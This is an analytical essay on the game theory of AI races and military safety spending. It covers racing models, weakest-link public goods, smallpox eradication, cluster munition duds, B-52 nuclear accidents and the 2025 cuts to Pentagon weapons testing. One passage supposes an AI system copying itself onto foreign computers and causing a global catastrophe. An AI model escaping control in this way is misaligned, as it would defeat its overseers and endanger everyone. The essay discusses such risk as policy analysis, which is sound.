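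In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider a leader and a laggard. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind will risk using an unsafe version, so letting it catch up can lower the risk. Making the technology safer can also increase the danger, through what they call risk compensation. For example, both states might leave a system unused if it has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but if engineers reduce the chance to 3 per cent, both might deploy it and create a risk that neither was taking before.

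#### When the shared disaster cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) argues that the size of the disaster may not deter a racing state. Suppose a working AGI is worth 100 to whichever state deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10, and it has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each state loses 500. The state that goes first expects 60 − 200 − 10, or −150. If it lets its rival go first, it expects −200. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. Raising the loss from an unsafe AGI to 5,000 lowers both results equally, so going first is still better by 50. Tan calls the cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

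A state that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's system had only a 50 per cent chance of being safe, the advantage of going first would double from 50 to 100, and a larger disaster would increase it further.

The argument depends on the rival deploying anyway, so that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. If the rival would also wait, both states could avoid the loss. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. He explains the difference by saying that the states in their model are deciding whether to start racing, while those in his are already in the race. Much therefore depends on what each government believes about the other, and two governments could end up in the suicide region because each wrongly thinks the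 other has decided to deploy.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work after the incidents of 2026, which is slight evidence against this prediction. But they are companies rather than states, their early pauses lasted only weeks, and neither left the race.

Sharing the prize might work better. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extended the Armstrong model by having every company pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If companies pledge half and value the causes that receive it as highly as their own profits, the pledge halves their effective enmity, which would eliminate the 50 per cent risk in the two-team example. States could similarly share medicines or revenue from AI, but military superiority would be much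 harder to share.

#### How much of the racing comes from ignoring other people's losses?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the motives for racing, using a model of three AI companies rather than states. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits research by all three, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent.

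Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk, so that a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the total by at least 0.0825. That threshold has three parts:

- 0.0025 for ordinary impatience
- 0.005 because the company ignores the harm its speed does to the other two
- 0.075 because it wants to win the commercial prize.

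On this measure, rivalry matters 15 times as much as ignoring the others' losses. But the two reinforce each other, so their importance depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing rivalry first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes only 39 per cent, so its average share is 65 per cent. If the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead of 75, rivalry's average share falls to 44 per cent, and ignoring the others' losses accounts for the larger share.

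The companies also race faster when safety improves, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe would expect. In Gan's calculations, more productive safety research still lowers the risk, but the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Gan assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 0.075 is therefore the part that the other two motives don't explain. Gan also counts catastrophe losses only to the three companies, so the only losses each company ignores in the model are those of its two competitors. Counting losses to the rest of the world would make the best speed for everyone even slower, and would probably attribute more of the danger to losses that the companies ignore.

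## Is safety against a global AI catastrophe set by the least careful state?

If any country's AI could cause a worldwide catastrophe, strict testing in one country gives little protection against carelessness in another. How much protection it gives depends on how the efforts of different states combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways separate contributions can combine to produce a public good, a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they contributed to it.

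For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds the dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. For a summed good, only the total matters. A cut in greenhouse gases, for example, does as much good whichever country makes it. For a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets the level. Once American researchers had developed polio vaccines, every country could use them.

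Hirshleifer expected the least free riding with weakest-link goods, because a landowner who neglects his dike floods his own fields too, and the most with best-shot goods, where everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found both patterns in experiments where people chose their contributions in turn.

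### The last countries with smallpox

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country where it still spreads can reinfect the rest. In *Eradication versus control*, the economist Scott Barrett estimates that the smallpox campaign returned about $450 to the world for every dollar of international funding. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home, but eradication let them stop vaccinating, which saved the United States alone about $150 million a year. The United States could have paid the whole international bill of roughly $100 million and still gained 50 times what it spent.

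Even so, the smallpox campaign nearly ran out of money. Donors' cash contributions came to less than $200,000 a year in the first seven years, according to Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, which puts the overall return at a lower 90 to 1. The countries where smallpox persisted were mostly willing to eliminate it. India had tried but failed because it lacked the expertise and administrative capacity. The Center for Global Development reports that these countries eventually paid $200 million and foreign donors $98 million. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977.

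Barrett also asks whether the last country with a disease would choose to eliminate it. If the country would gain more than it pays once every other country has succeeded, it needs only an assurance that the others will do their part. Otherwise, somebody has to pay it or force it to act. Other countries' success can weaken its incentive to vaccinate, since it then imports fewer infections.

### The weakest-link game

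Suppose each of n states chooses a safety level s, which costs it c per unit. Every state then receives v for each unit of the lowest level anyone has chosen. The payoff to state i is

v·min(s₁,…,sₙ) − c·sᵢ

where v is greater than c. Let v be 2 and c be 1, and suppose three states are all at level 5, so that each receives 10 and pays 5. A state that moved up to 6 would pay 1 more and receive nothing for it, because the lowest level would still be 5. A state that moved down to 4 would save 1 and lose 2. No state gains by moving alone, which makes this an equilibrium.

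The same argument applies to any level the three states share. If 7 is the highest level available, they could all settle there and earn 7 each, or settle at zero and earn nothing.

States in this game skimp because they don't trust each other to take care, not because they want to free ride. A free rider gains by saving money while others take care, but here a state that did so would lose more in protection than it saved. It skimps only if it expects another state to, because a state that chose 7 while another chose 1 would pay 7 and receive 2.

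One state can still leave everyone unprotected, without being hostile or reckless, if safety costs it more than it gains. It will choose zero safety whatever the others do, and the others then have no reason to pay for more. Suppose each unit of safety is worth 100 to the world and costs each state 2. A state that bears 4 per cent of the harm gains 4 per unit, so it takes part. A state that bears 1 per cent gains only 1, so it stays out. The others could cheaply persuade it to take part by paying it slightly more than 1 per unit.

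### What people do when they play it

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran this game with students at Texas A&M University and published the results in 1990. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and afterwards normally learned only the lowest choice in the group. In each round a student earned

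$0.60 + $0.20 × lowest effort − $0.10 × own effort

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

| Players | Cost of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | $0.10 per unit | 72% chose 1 within ten rounds |
| The same groups | Free | 96% chose 7 by the fifth round |
| The same groups | $0.10 again | 84% chose 1 within five rounds |
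| Pairs who stayed together | $0.10 | 90% chose 7 within seven rounds |
| Pairs who changed every round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

The students understood the game, since nearly all of them chose 7 when effort was free. The large groups collapsed because each student had to trust so many others. If a student expects every other player to choose either 7 or 1, then with these payoffs 7 is the better choice only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. That requires just over 50 per cent confidence in a single partner, but about 95 per cent confidence in each of 14 others.

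Later experiments found several ways to restore cooperation. Roberto Weber showed in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) that groups often coordinated well if they began as a pair and added members slowly, provided the newcomers saw how the earlier rounds had gone. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper took groups of four whose coordination had collapsed and raised the reward for coordinating. Effort recovered, and a small increase worked about as well as a large one. Effort mostly stayed high when the reward fell again.

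Information about what other players expect or intend can also help. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play a related game in which earnings depended on the median choice instead of the lowest. Players could infer from a high price that the others expected to do well, and they reached the best outcome. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) found that letting players send free messages beforehand raised effort, though less reliably when earnings depended on the lowest choice.

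Fixed pairs most closely resemble the United States and China, which deal with each other repeatedly. But a student who misjudged a partner lost a few cents and could try again in the next round. Governments also know much less about each other's safety work than these students knew about the lowest effort in their group.

### When every state adds some risk

With a dike, only the lowest stretch matters. AI is probably different, because a careful state's system might also fail. Let pᵢ be the chance that state i's AI causes a global catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance that the world avoids one is

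(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose two careful states each have a 1 per cent risk of causing a global catastrophe and a third has a 20 per cent risk. The chance of survival is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 78 per cent.

| Change | Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | – |
| One careful state removes all its risk | 79.2% | 0.8 |
| Both careful states remove all their risk | 80.0% | 1.6 |
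| The third state halves its risk to 10% | 88.2% | 9.8 |
| The third state cuts its risk to 1% | 97.0% | 18.6 |

A careful state would gain much more from halving the third state's risk than from removing its own. If it would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, removing its own risk is worth about 8 units to it, and halving the third state's risk is worth about 98. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about 98 units to halve the third state's risk, even if nobody else contributes. If that cost 150, neither careful state would pay for it alone, but both would gain by sharing the cost.

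Careful states have little reason to give up their precautions in this model, and much less than in the weakest-link game. The third state's carelessness makes a careful state's own precautions only about a fifth less valuable than they would be if the third state's risk were also 1 per cent. If the third state's risk were 90 per cent, the careful states would have a reason to give up, because their own care would seldom make a difference.

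When the risks are small and independent, the chance of catastrophe is close to their sum. Here the three risks add up to 22 per cent, and the exact chance is 21.6 per cent. Safety therefore behaves much like a summed good, and the main problem is again that each state ignores the harm it does to others. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) uses the term "weaker-link" for goods where the smallest contribution has the most effect but the others still count.

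Shared faults would make the dike a better comparison. If all three states used software with the same hidden flaw, the careful states' systems might fail only when the third state's system also failed. The total risk would then be 20 per cent, and removing the careful states' own 1 per cent would not reduce it. The formula also leaves out the possibility that systems that are safe separately could be dangerous together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of literature linking AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers on such collective failures.

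### Does military AI fit the weakest-link model?

The best argument that the least careful state sets everyone's level of safety is that a catastrophe might spread across borders. An AI system that could copy itself onto foreign computers would not stay in the country that built it, and one such system might be enough to cause a global catastrophe. *The Corona-Pandemic* (2020) makes the same point about disease, since an outbreak in one country puts all the others at risk. The argument does not apply to failures that stay local, such as a misdirected missile, because better testing in France protects people from French missiles whatever Russia does.

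A state affects the risk of a global AI catastrophe only if it has AI powerful enough to cause one. Few states could build such a system soon, so the number that must trust each other may be closer to two than to fifteen. That number could grow, because states can steal or buy AI models, and companies may publish them for anyone to download.

Protection against a runaway system might also be a best-shot good, because a country that discovered a reliable way to shut such systems down could share the method with everyone. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett argues that one country may well supply such a discovery if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The United States could justify a very large programme by that test, given how much it would lose in a global catastrophe.

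But a defence that one country discovers may only work if others use it too. One country's research was enough to produce a polio vaccine, while eradicating polio requires vaccination almost everywhere. An AI defence that works from outside the dangerous system, for example by detecting and blocking it on the internet, could protect countries that had done nothing. If developers must instead build the defence into each system, it can't protect anyone from the systems of a developer who leaves it out.

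The most serious objection is that skimping on safety may bring a military advantage. In the weakest-link game, a careless state gains only the money it saves. Suppose two states each choose whether to take a precaution that costs 1, and each receives 2 if both take it. Now suppose a state that skips the precaution while its rival takes it also gains an advantage g. The entries show what the first state receives.

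| First state | Rival takes care | Rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 1 | −1 |
| Skimps | g | 0 |

If g is below 1, each state wants to match the other, and assurance could be enough to make both take care. If g is above 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by skimping whatever the other does, so both end up with zero when they could have had 1 each. Trust does not solve this, because even a state that was certain its rival would take care would do better by skimping. Two-player experiments found the same difference. Written promises usually produced cooperation in a trust game, but in a prisoner's dilemma players promised to cooperate and then seldom did.

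Writers on AI disagree about which game-theoretic model describes competition between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states racing to build superintelligence. It finds that in some cases both prefer a joint pause to a race, and each fears only that the other will cheat. In other cases, each fears its rival's first-mover advantage more than it fears the catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes safety as a free-rider problem, in which each party wants the others to bear the cost.

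The answer probably depends on the precaution. A secure off switch may take little time to install and give a rival almost no advantage, so g is small and assurance could be enough. Six more months of testing might give a rival a lead in a crisis, which makes g large. An agreement between the same two governments could therefore work for the off switch but fail for the testing.

### How to strengthen a weak link

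The right remedy depends on why the least careful state takes so little care. If it lacks knowledge, others can share their safety methods, as the smallpox campaign shared vaccines and simple needles. A state that explains a testing method gives up little, because it can still use the method itself. But the explanation may reveal how its own weapons work, and the recipient may suspect a trick. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The United States did not share its coded locks, partly because of obstacles in American law and partly because Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch that would let Americans disable the weapons. Shared AI software would raise the same suspicion, and hidden functions would be harder to find in it than in a lock.

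If a state knows what to do but gains too little from doing it, other states can pay. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, richer countries agreed in 1990 to cover poorer countries' extra costs, and had contributed $1.6 billion by the time Barrett wrote his chapter. The United States set a military precedent in 1991, when it began paying to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. The programme helped to deactivate more than 7,000 nuclear warheads.

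Those payments went to countries that were short of money and no longer enemies. Subsidizing a current rival could free up money for its weapons, and a state might even neglect safety in order to be paid to improve it. The careful states may also leave each other to pay, as countries did with smallpox. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that theory gave no reason to expect free riding on the funding, yet the campaign still struggled to raise the money.

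Where distrust is the problem, states need ways to check on each other, and it helps to choose rules that inspectors can easily verify. From the 1920s, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but nobody could see what a ship did in mid-ocean. In the 1970s they instead adopted a treaty requiring tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. Port inspectors can see whether a ship has these tanks, and ports could turn away ships without them. According to Barrett, compliance has been perfect, and by late 2003 the treaty covered almost 97 per cent of the world's tonnage.

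A promise that an AI system is safe is hard to inspect, as the old limits on discharges were. A physical cut-off at a data centre would be easier to inspect, though inspectors would need to know that the state had no other data centre. Software is harder to inspect than a physical cut-off, since a government could show inspectors one version and deploy another.

If states skimp on safety to gain an advantage, an agreement has to remove that advantage. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of consumption, had joined, so no country had to commit alone. Barrett argues that these terms turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game where each country wanted to join if enough others did. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips to states that refused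 inspection.

Excluding a state from trade works only if it cannot trade elsewhere. The Atlantic tuna commission also restricted trade with countries that broke its rules, but it had only about 35 members, so offenders could sell their fish to other countries. A large country shut out of the chip trade might make its own chips, and would then have less reason to admit inspectors. The threat is more useful against a small state that depends on imports. Exclusion could also keep such a state from ever obtaining a powerful system, in which case it would add no risk.

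*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a related remedy for AI companies, which is to make them all jointly liable for the largest losses. Each developer gains by cutting corners, even though one careless developer could cause a disaster that devastates the whole industry. Joint liability would give each a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. No insurer or court could impose it on states.

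In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger propose that several parties govern a powerful AI together and that each have the authority to start a shutdown. The most cautious party could then stop the system, so the least careful one would no longer set the level of safety. Two rivals might accept this for a civilian system they had built together, but they would hardly accept it for a weapon, since each would expect the other to switch it off at the start of a war.

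## Is safety spending lower where others bear the cost?

A state underinvests in safety if it stops spending while another dollar would still prevent more than a dollar of harm, counting everyone's losses equally. In the care model, a state stops when its last dollar saves it one dollar. If it bears a share β of the harm, that last dollar prevents 1/β dollars of harm in total. A state that bears the whole loss stops at a return of $1, while a state that bears a tenth stops at $10 and passes up many cheap improvements. Haste also raises these figures. If delay doubles the cost of safety work, they become $2 and $20.

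Haste should therefore lead militaries to skip worthwhile precautions regardless of whom they protect. If it also matters who bears the harm, the most worthwhile of the skipped precautions should be those that protect outsiders.

A small safety budget alone does not prove underinvestment. The direct line between Washington and Moscow was cheap, and spending another billion dollars on it would have added almost no benefit. A budget may also be small because the harm is rare, because nobody knows of a measure that works, or because the spending is counted in another budget, as when a better sensor adds to the price of a missile.

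### The record for each type of failure

The borne shares below are the rough judgements used earlier. Most of the other entries are American.

| Type of failure | Borne share | Known spending or staff | Response after a major failure | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fratricide | High | $132.4 million committed to vehicle identification by 2000, about $1 billion more planned or unfunded | Beacons in 1991, position reporting by 2003 | Partly. The Gettysburg's identification equipment was failing in 2024 |
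| Mission failure | High | Testing office with 126 civilian posts, cut to 30 in 2025 and later raised to 45 | Physical throttles after the McCain collision | Throttles announced in 2019, testing office cut in 2025 |
| Harm to foreign civilians | Low | About $80 million a year and 150 to 200 staff, cut to about 24 | Action plan after the 2021 Kabul strike | Under three years |
| Inadvertent escalation | Middling | No public total | Hotline after the Cuban missile crisis | Decades |
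| Global loss of control | Low as a fraction | Under $100 million a year, by Shulman and Thornley's estimate | No global failure yet. AI companies paused some work in 2026 | Weeks |

These sums aren't directly comparable, because the vehicle identification figures cover one kind of equipment over many years, while the $80 million is one year's cost of a whole programme, much of it for staff. The Army also never committed most of the money for vehicle identification. If it had spread its $132.4 million evenly over the eight years to 2000, it would have spent about $17 million a year, far less than the civilian programme later cost. But that figure excludes training, aircraft transponders and Blue Force Tracking, and the civilian figure excludes precision weapons and military lawyers.

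It is more useful to compare how many lives each measure had to save to justify its cost. If a life is valued at $10 million, the full vehicle identification system had to save about 114 lives, while friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the whole Gulf War. The civilian programme had to save eight lives a year. Three American strikes in Yemen in April 2025 and the strike on the Minab school ten months later killed about 300 people, according to counts by the Pentagon and the Iranian prosecutor. Preventing one in 40 of those deaths would have justified the programme's cost that year. The civilian programme, which protected outsiders, was therefore probably better value, as the claim predicts. However, nobody has shown that it could have prevented even that many deaths.

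The last column does not follow the borne share. The hotline lasted longest, though it addresses escalation, where the share is only moderate. This is probably because a hotline costs little to keep open, whereas a large team of specialists is an obvious place to save money.

### Duds that hurt both sides

Cluster munitions make a better test, because the same fault endangers both the state's own troops and foreign civilians. These bombs, shells and rockets open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing, and these duds can kill whoever disturbs them, sometimes decades later.

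GAO reported that American duds killed 22 US soldiers and injured 58 in the 1991 Gulf War. An earlier GAO review counted at least 25 deaths from American bomblets, and the Army attributed 16 of those deaths to improper handling. On either count, bomblets killed well over half as many Americans as friendly fire did.

Duds also slowed the Army down. They littered 20 miles of one division's supply route, and disposal teams needed about five days to clear two lanes. The Army had bought these weapons expecting to fire them at Soviet forces from defensive positions in Europe, and had not planned to advance over the same ground. It therefore seems to have underestimated its own share of the harm when it chose the design.

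After the war the Army could protect its soldiers with fuzes that destroyed bomblets that failed to explode, which would also protect farmers and children, or with maps, warnings and training, which would protect only the troops. In 1994 the Army estimated that fitting nearly a billion bomblets with these fuzes, or replacing them, would cost $29 billion. In 1996 it lowered the estimate to $11–12 billion. The Pentagon told Congress in 2000 that it would not modify its existing stock. By then it had rewritten its manuals, which advised units to go around fields of duds or cross them in armoured vehicles.

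This resembles the earlier example of a state that buys beacons for its own vehicles instead of a sensor that protects everyone. The cheaper remedy was also incomplete, because the new manuals still let commanders decide whether to report and mark such fields.

Refusing to modify the whole stock was not clearly a mistake. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, an $11 billion programme has to prevent 1,100 deaths to justify its cost, and the Army might never fire most of the bomblets. But the Army also calculated that for the bomblets it did fire, new fuzes would cost about as much as cleaning up the duds. On that estimate, the saving on clean-up would cover the cost of those fuzes, even without counting the lives saved. Kuwait, however, paid for the clean-up after 1991, so the saving would not have gone to the Pentagon.

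The Army could not know which bomblets it would fire, but it could guess. It also priced a smaller programme for the ammunition that units carried or kept on ships. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions a Foreseeable Hazard in Iraq* (2003) found a budget request to refit 24,345 artillery shells. At 72 bomblets per shell, those shells held less than 0.2 per cent of the bomblets in stock.

#### The one-percent standard

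A January 2001 rule called for future bomblets to work at least 99 per cent of the time, but let the armed forces keep the old ones. On 30 May 2008, more than 100 countries agreed on a treaty banning most cluster munitions. The United States had stayed out of the talks, but three weeks later the Pentagon adopted a policy much stricter than the 2001 rule. After 2018, its forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, and commanders could not waive this limit. The Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) gave protecting civilians as the reason.

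The sequence supports the idea that the share matters. The deaths of American soldiers led to better designs for future weapons, whereas international pressure over harm to civilians made duds a diplomatic problem and led to a deadline for the old stock. Still, the Army had been asking for a dud rate below 1 per cent since 1994, when its reason was to protect soldiers.

The deadline never took effect. In November 2017 the Pentagon let commanders use the old munitions in extreme situations until it had enough replacements, and set no new date. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) quotes the stated reasons, which include new threats and "several years of budgets that under-invested in replacement systems". Officials also pointed to a possible war with North Korea. So the Pentagon adopted a standard that protected outsiders but did not fund it in time.

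The reversal was only partial. The 2017 policy still required newly bought munitions to meet the 1 per cent limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds. The Army also bought a rocket warhead that scatters metal fragments and leaves no bomblets. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, as of 2023 the country had used cluster munitions only once since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in Yemen in 2009. It had last budgeted money to make new ones in 2007.

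Other countries' choices suggest that states may keep or use old bomblets for reasons other than indifference to foreigners. *The terrible history behind cluster munitions*, in Popular Science, reports the Pentagon's claim that the shells the United States gave Ukraine in 2023 had a dud rate below 2.35 per cent. An Army study in 2000 had found a rate above 14 per cent for the bomblets in such shells. Ukraine is fielding the shells, and its own soldiers and farmers will live among the duds, but it wanted them because it was short of ammunition. South Korea would probably fire its cluster munitions on or near its own soil, and it has said it cannot afford to replace them all. A state may accept duds even when it bears nearly all the harm, if it thinks the alternative is losing a war.

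### Why the nuclear bomber flights ended

During the 1960s the United States kept B-52 bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 17 January 1966 one of the bombers collided with a tanker aircraft above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. The crash killed seven American airmen and no Spaniards. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over fields. The US Navy needed almost three months to recover a third bomb from the sea. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to South Carolina, but some plutonium remains at Palomares.

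Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, after a fire on board. One airman died, and the explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered plutonium again. Danish and Greenlandic workers helped with the clean-up. In 1995 the Danish government paid about 1,700 workers 50,000 kroner each, so Danish taxpayers bore part of the cost of the accident.

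Everyone killed in the two accidents was American, but the contamination was in Spain and Greenland, and a nuclear explosion would have killed far more Spaniards or Greenlanders than airmen. The American response to Palomares was mainly limited to Spain, which had complained. Within two weeks, Washington had promised to stop nuclear-armed flights over Spain and Spain had formally banned them, but the bombers continued to fly elsewhere.

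Scott Sagan describes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) how in 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed ending the flights. Long-range missiles had made the bombers less necessary, a radar network could warn of an attack, and cancellation would save money. The Air Force objected, and they compromised on four bombers a day. Within days of the Thule crash, the Air Force took nuclear weapons off the flights.

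So the Thule crash determined when the flights ended, but they were already losing their military value. In January 1961, a B-52 had broken up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three crew members and dropping two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. Americans would have suffered most from an explosion there, but the flights continued at a time when the United States had few missiles to replace the bombers. If safety decisions depended only on the share of the cost the United States bore, Goldsboro should have ended the flights and Thule should have had less effect.

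The accidents also led to a more lasting remedy, an explosive that is very unlikely to go off in a crash or fire. American laboratories developed it and began putting it into nuclear bombs in the late 1970s. It protects everybody beneath an aircraft, whatever their nationality. However, the warheads on the Navy's Trident missiles still use the older kind, which gives more energy for its weight. An accident while loading those missiles would mainly endanger Americans near two submarine bases, so the military accepted more risk to its own country in return for better performance.

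### The 2025 cuts to weapons testing

If the Pentagon neglected only the safety of outsiders, it would have protected the office that checks whether weapons work for American troops. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it feared the armed services were not testing their weapons properly. The office approves test plans, watches the tests and reports the results to Congress independently of the services, though it doesn't run most tests itself.

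On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The figures by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89 posts for May 2025, perhaps because they leave out units the order abolished.

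| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he promised savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he gave a broader reason, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are in more danger waiting for a good weapon than using an imperfect one. That can be true, but it becomes hard to check if fewer people measure the weapons' flaws.

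The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, so the cuts do not account for the whole fall. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Staff told GAO that they each now handled more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that the services might use the fast track to avoid required tests. The order also abolished the directorate responsible for emerging technologies, which is a poor sign for AI testing.

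Senator Elizabeth Warren said the staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office would lead to service members' deaths (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still test their own weapons. GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

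These cuts allow the comparison proposed earlier between two kinds of safety work under the same pressure. In 2025 the department shrank both its testing office and its programme for preventing civilian harm. In each case it called work redundant and wanted to move faster. By January 2026 the testing office had 36 per cent of its original 126 posts, or about half according to GAO's figures. The civilian harm programme kept 12 to 16 per cent of its staff.

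The difference is in the direction the care model predicts, but it is much smaller than in the invented example, where haste cut the budget by a fifth for the state's own protection and by three quarters at a borne share of 0.1. The contrast between the two offices is also imperfect, because testers who discover that a weapon hits the wrong targets protect civilians too, and the civilian programme saves missiles. The Pentagon also did not restore the posts closest to soldiers first. The land warfare team, which had been the largest, regained only one of the 15 posts it lost.

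### Rival explanations

Both offices shrank, and haste explains this better than the borne share does. Khlaaf and West (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They say developers and officials cite a race with China to justify abandoning the fixed limits on risk that engineers set for nuclear power and other dangerous systems. They argue that lower standards endanger military personnel as well as civilians. If they are right, safety is neglected in every row of the table. But they do not compare spending across the rows, so their argument is not evidence that safety is neglected equally.

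Organisations learn little from rare failures, which helps to explain why known faults in the Patriot's identification system persisted until 2003. The Army had strong reasons to avoid shooting down friendly pilots but little experience of such accidents. In Afghanistan, NATO had hundreds of civilian deaths to study each year, and the toll fell after it began tracking them. If only the share of the cost each organisation bore mattered, we would expect the Army to have learned faster than NATO. But rarity cannot explain the case of the old bomblets, because disposal teams had found about 118,000 duds in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors.

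Some safety properties are also hard to observe. The Pentagon said that only one in 10,000 of its self-destructing mines failed to destroy itself. It dropped or fired about 118,000 of them in the Gulf War, so about 12 should have remained. GAO reports that a contractor clearing just one sector counted 1,977. The Pentagon disputed the count but offered no figures of its own. The count did include more mines of one type than American forces said they had fired. Proving-ground tests may have been a poor guide to how the mines behave in soft sand. A government that believes overly favorable test results will spend too little on reliability, regardless of whom the duds harm. The same problem arises when AI software is used in conditions that its tests did not include.

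Of two remedies for friendly fire, the Army bought position reporting, which also helps commanders move their forces, and stalled on transponders, which have little other use. Both protected American troops, so the share of the cost the military bears can't explain the difference. The preference for a more powerful explosive over a safer one in Trident warheads fits the same pattern. These cases support Michael Horowitz's view that militaries want weapons that work, but they also suggest that militaries value safety most when it comes with better performance. Civilians benefit from that only when a measure that improves performance happens to protect them too.

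Domestic politics best explains what happened to the civilian harm programme. The Kabul strike put it on the agenda in 2021, and a new administration dismantled most of it in 2025, although the direct cost to the United States of killing a foreign family had hardly changed. This explanation only partly competes with the model. If the new administration cares less about foreign lives than the last one did, its β is lower, and the model predicts such a cut. Party alone explains cluster munitions policy less well. One Republican administration set the deadline in 2008, another removed it, and the Democratic administration that followed still had the looser policy in 2023.

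One case goes directly against the claim that safety spending is lower where others bear the cost. After the Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655, it paid for years of research on displays and training, although everyone who died was a foreign civilian. It probably did so because clearer displays would benefit its own ships as well as foreign civilians. The evidence against the claim would be much stronger if a state had paid for a costly measure that protected only foreigners, without pressure from allies, voters or courts, but none of the cases here meets those conditions.

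### How far these cases reach

The table has only about a dozen cases, and they are not independent. Most come from one department of one country and share the same officials, laws and buying methods. The table also includes only cases that became public. An army that quietly fixed a fault before it killed anyone would rarely leave a record, and a failure that killed only villagers in a remote area might never become known.

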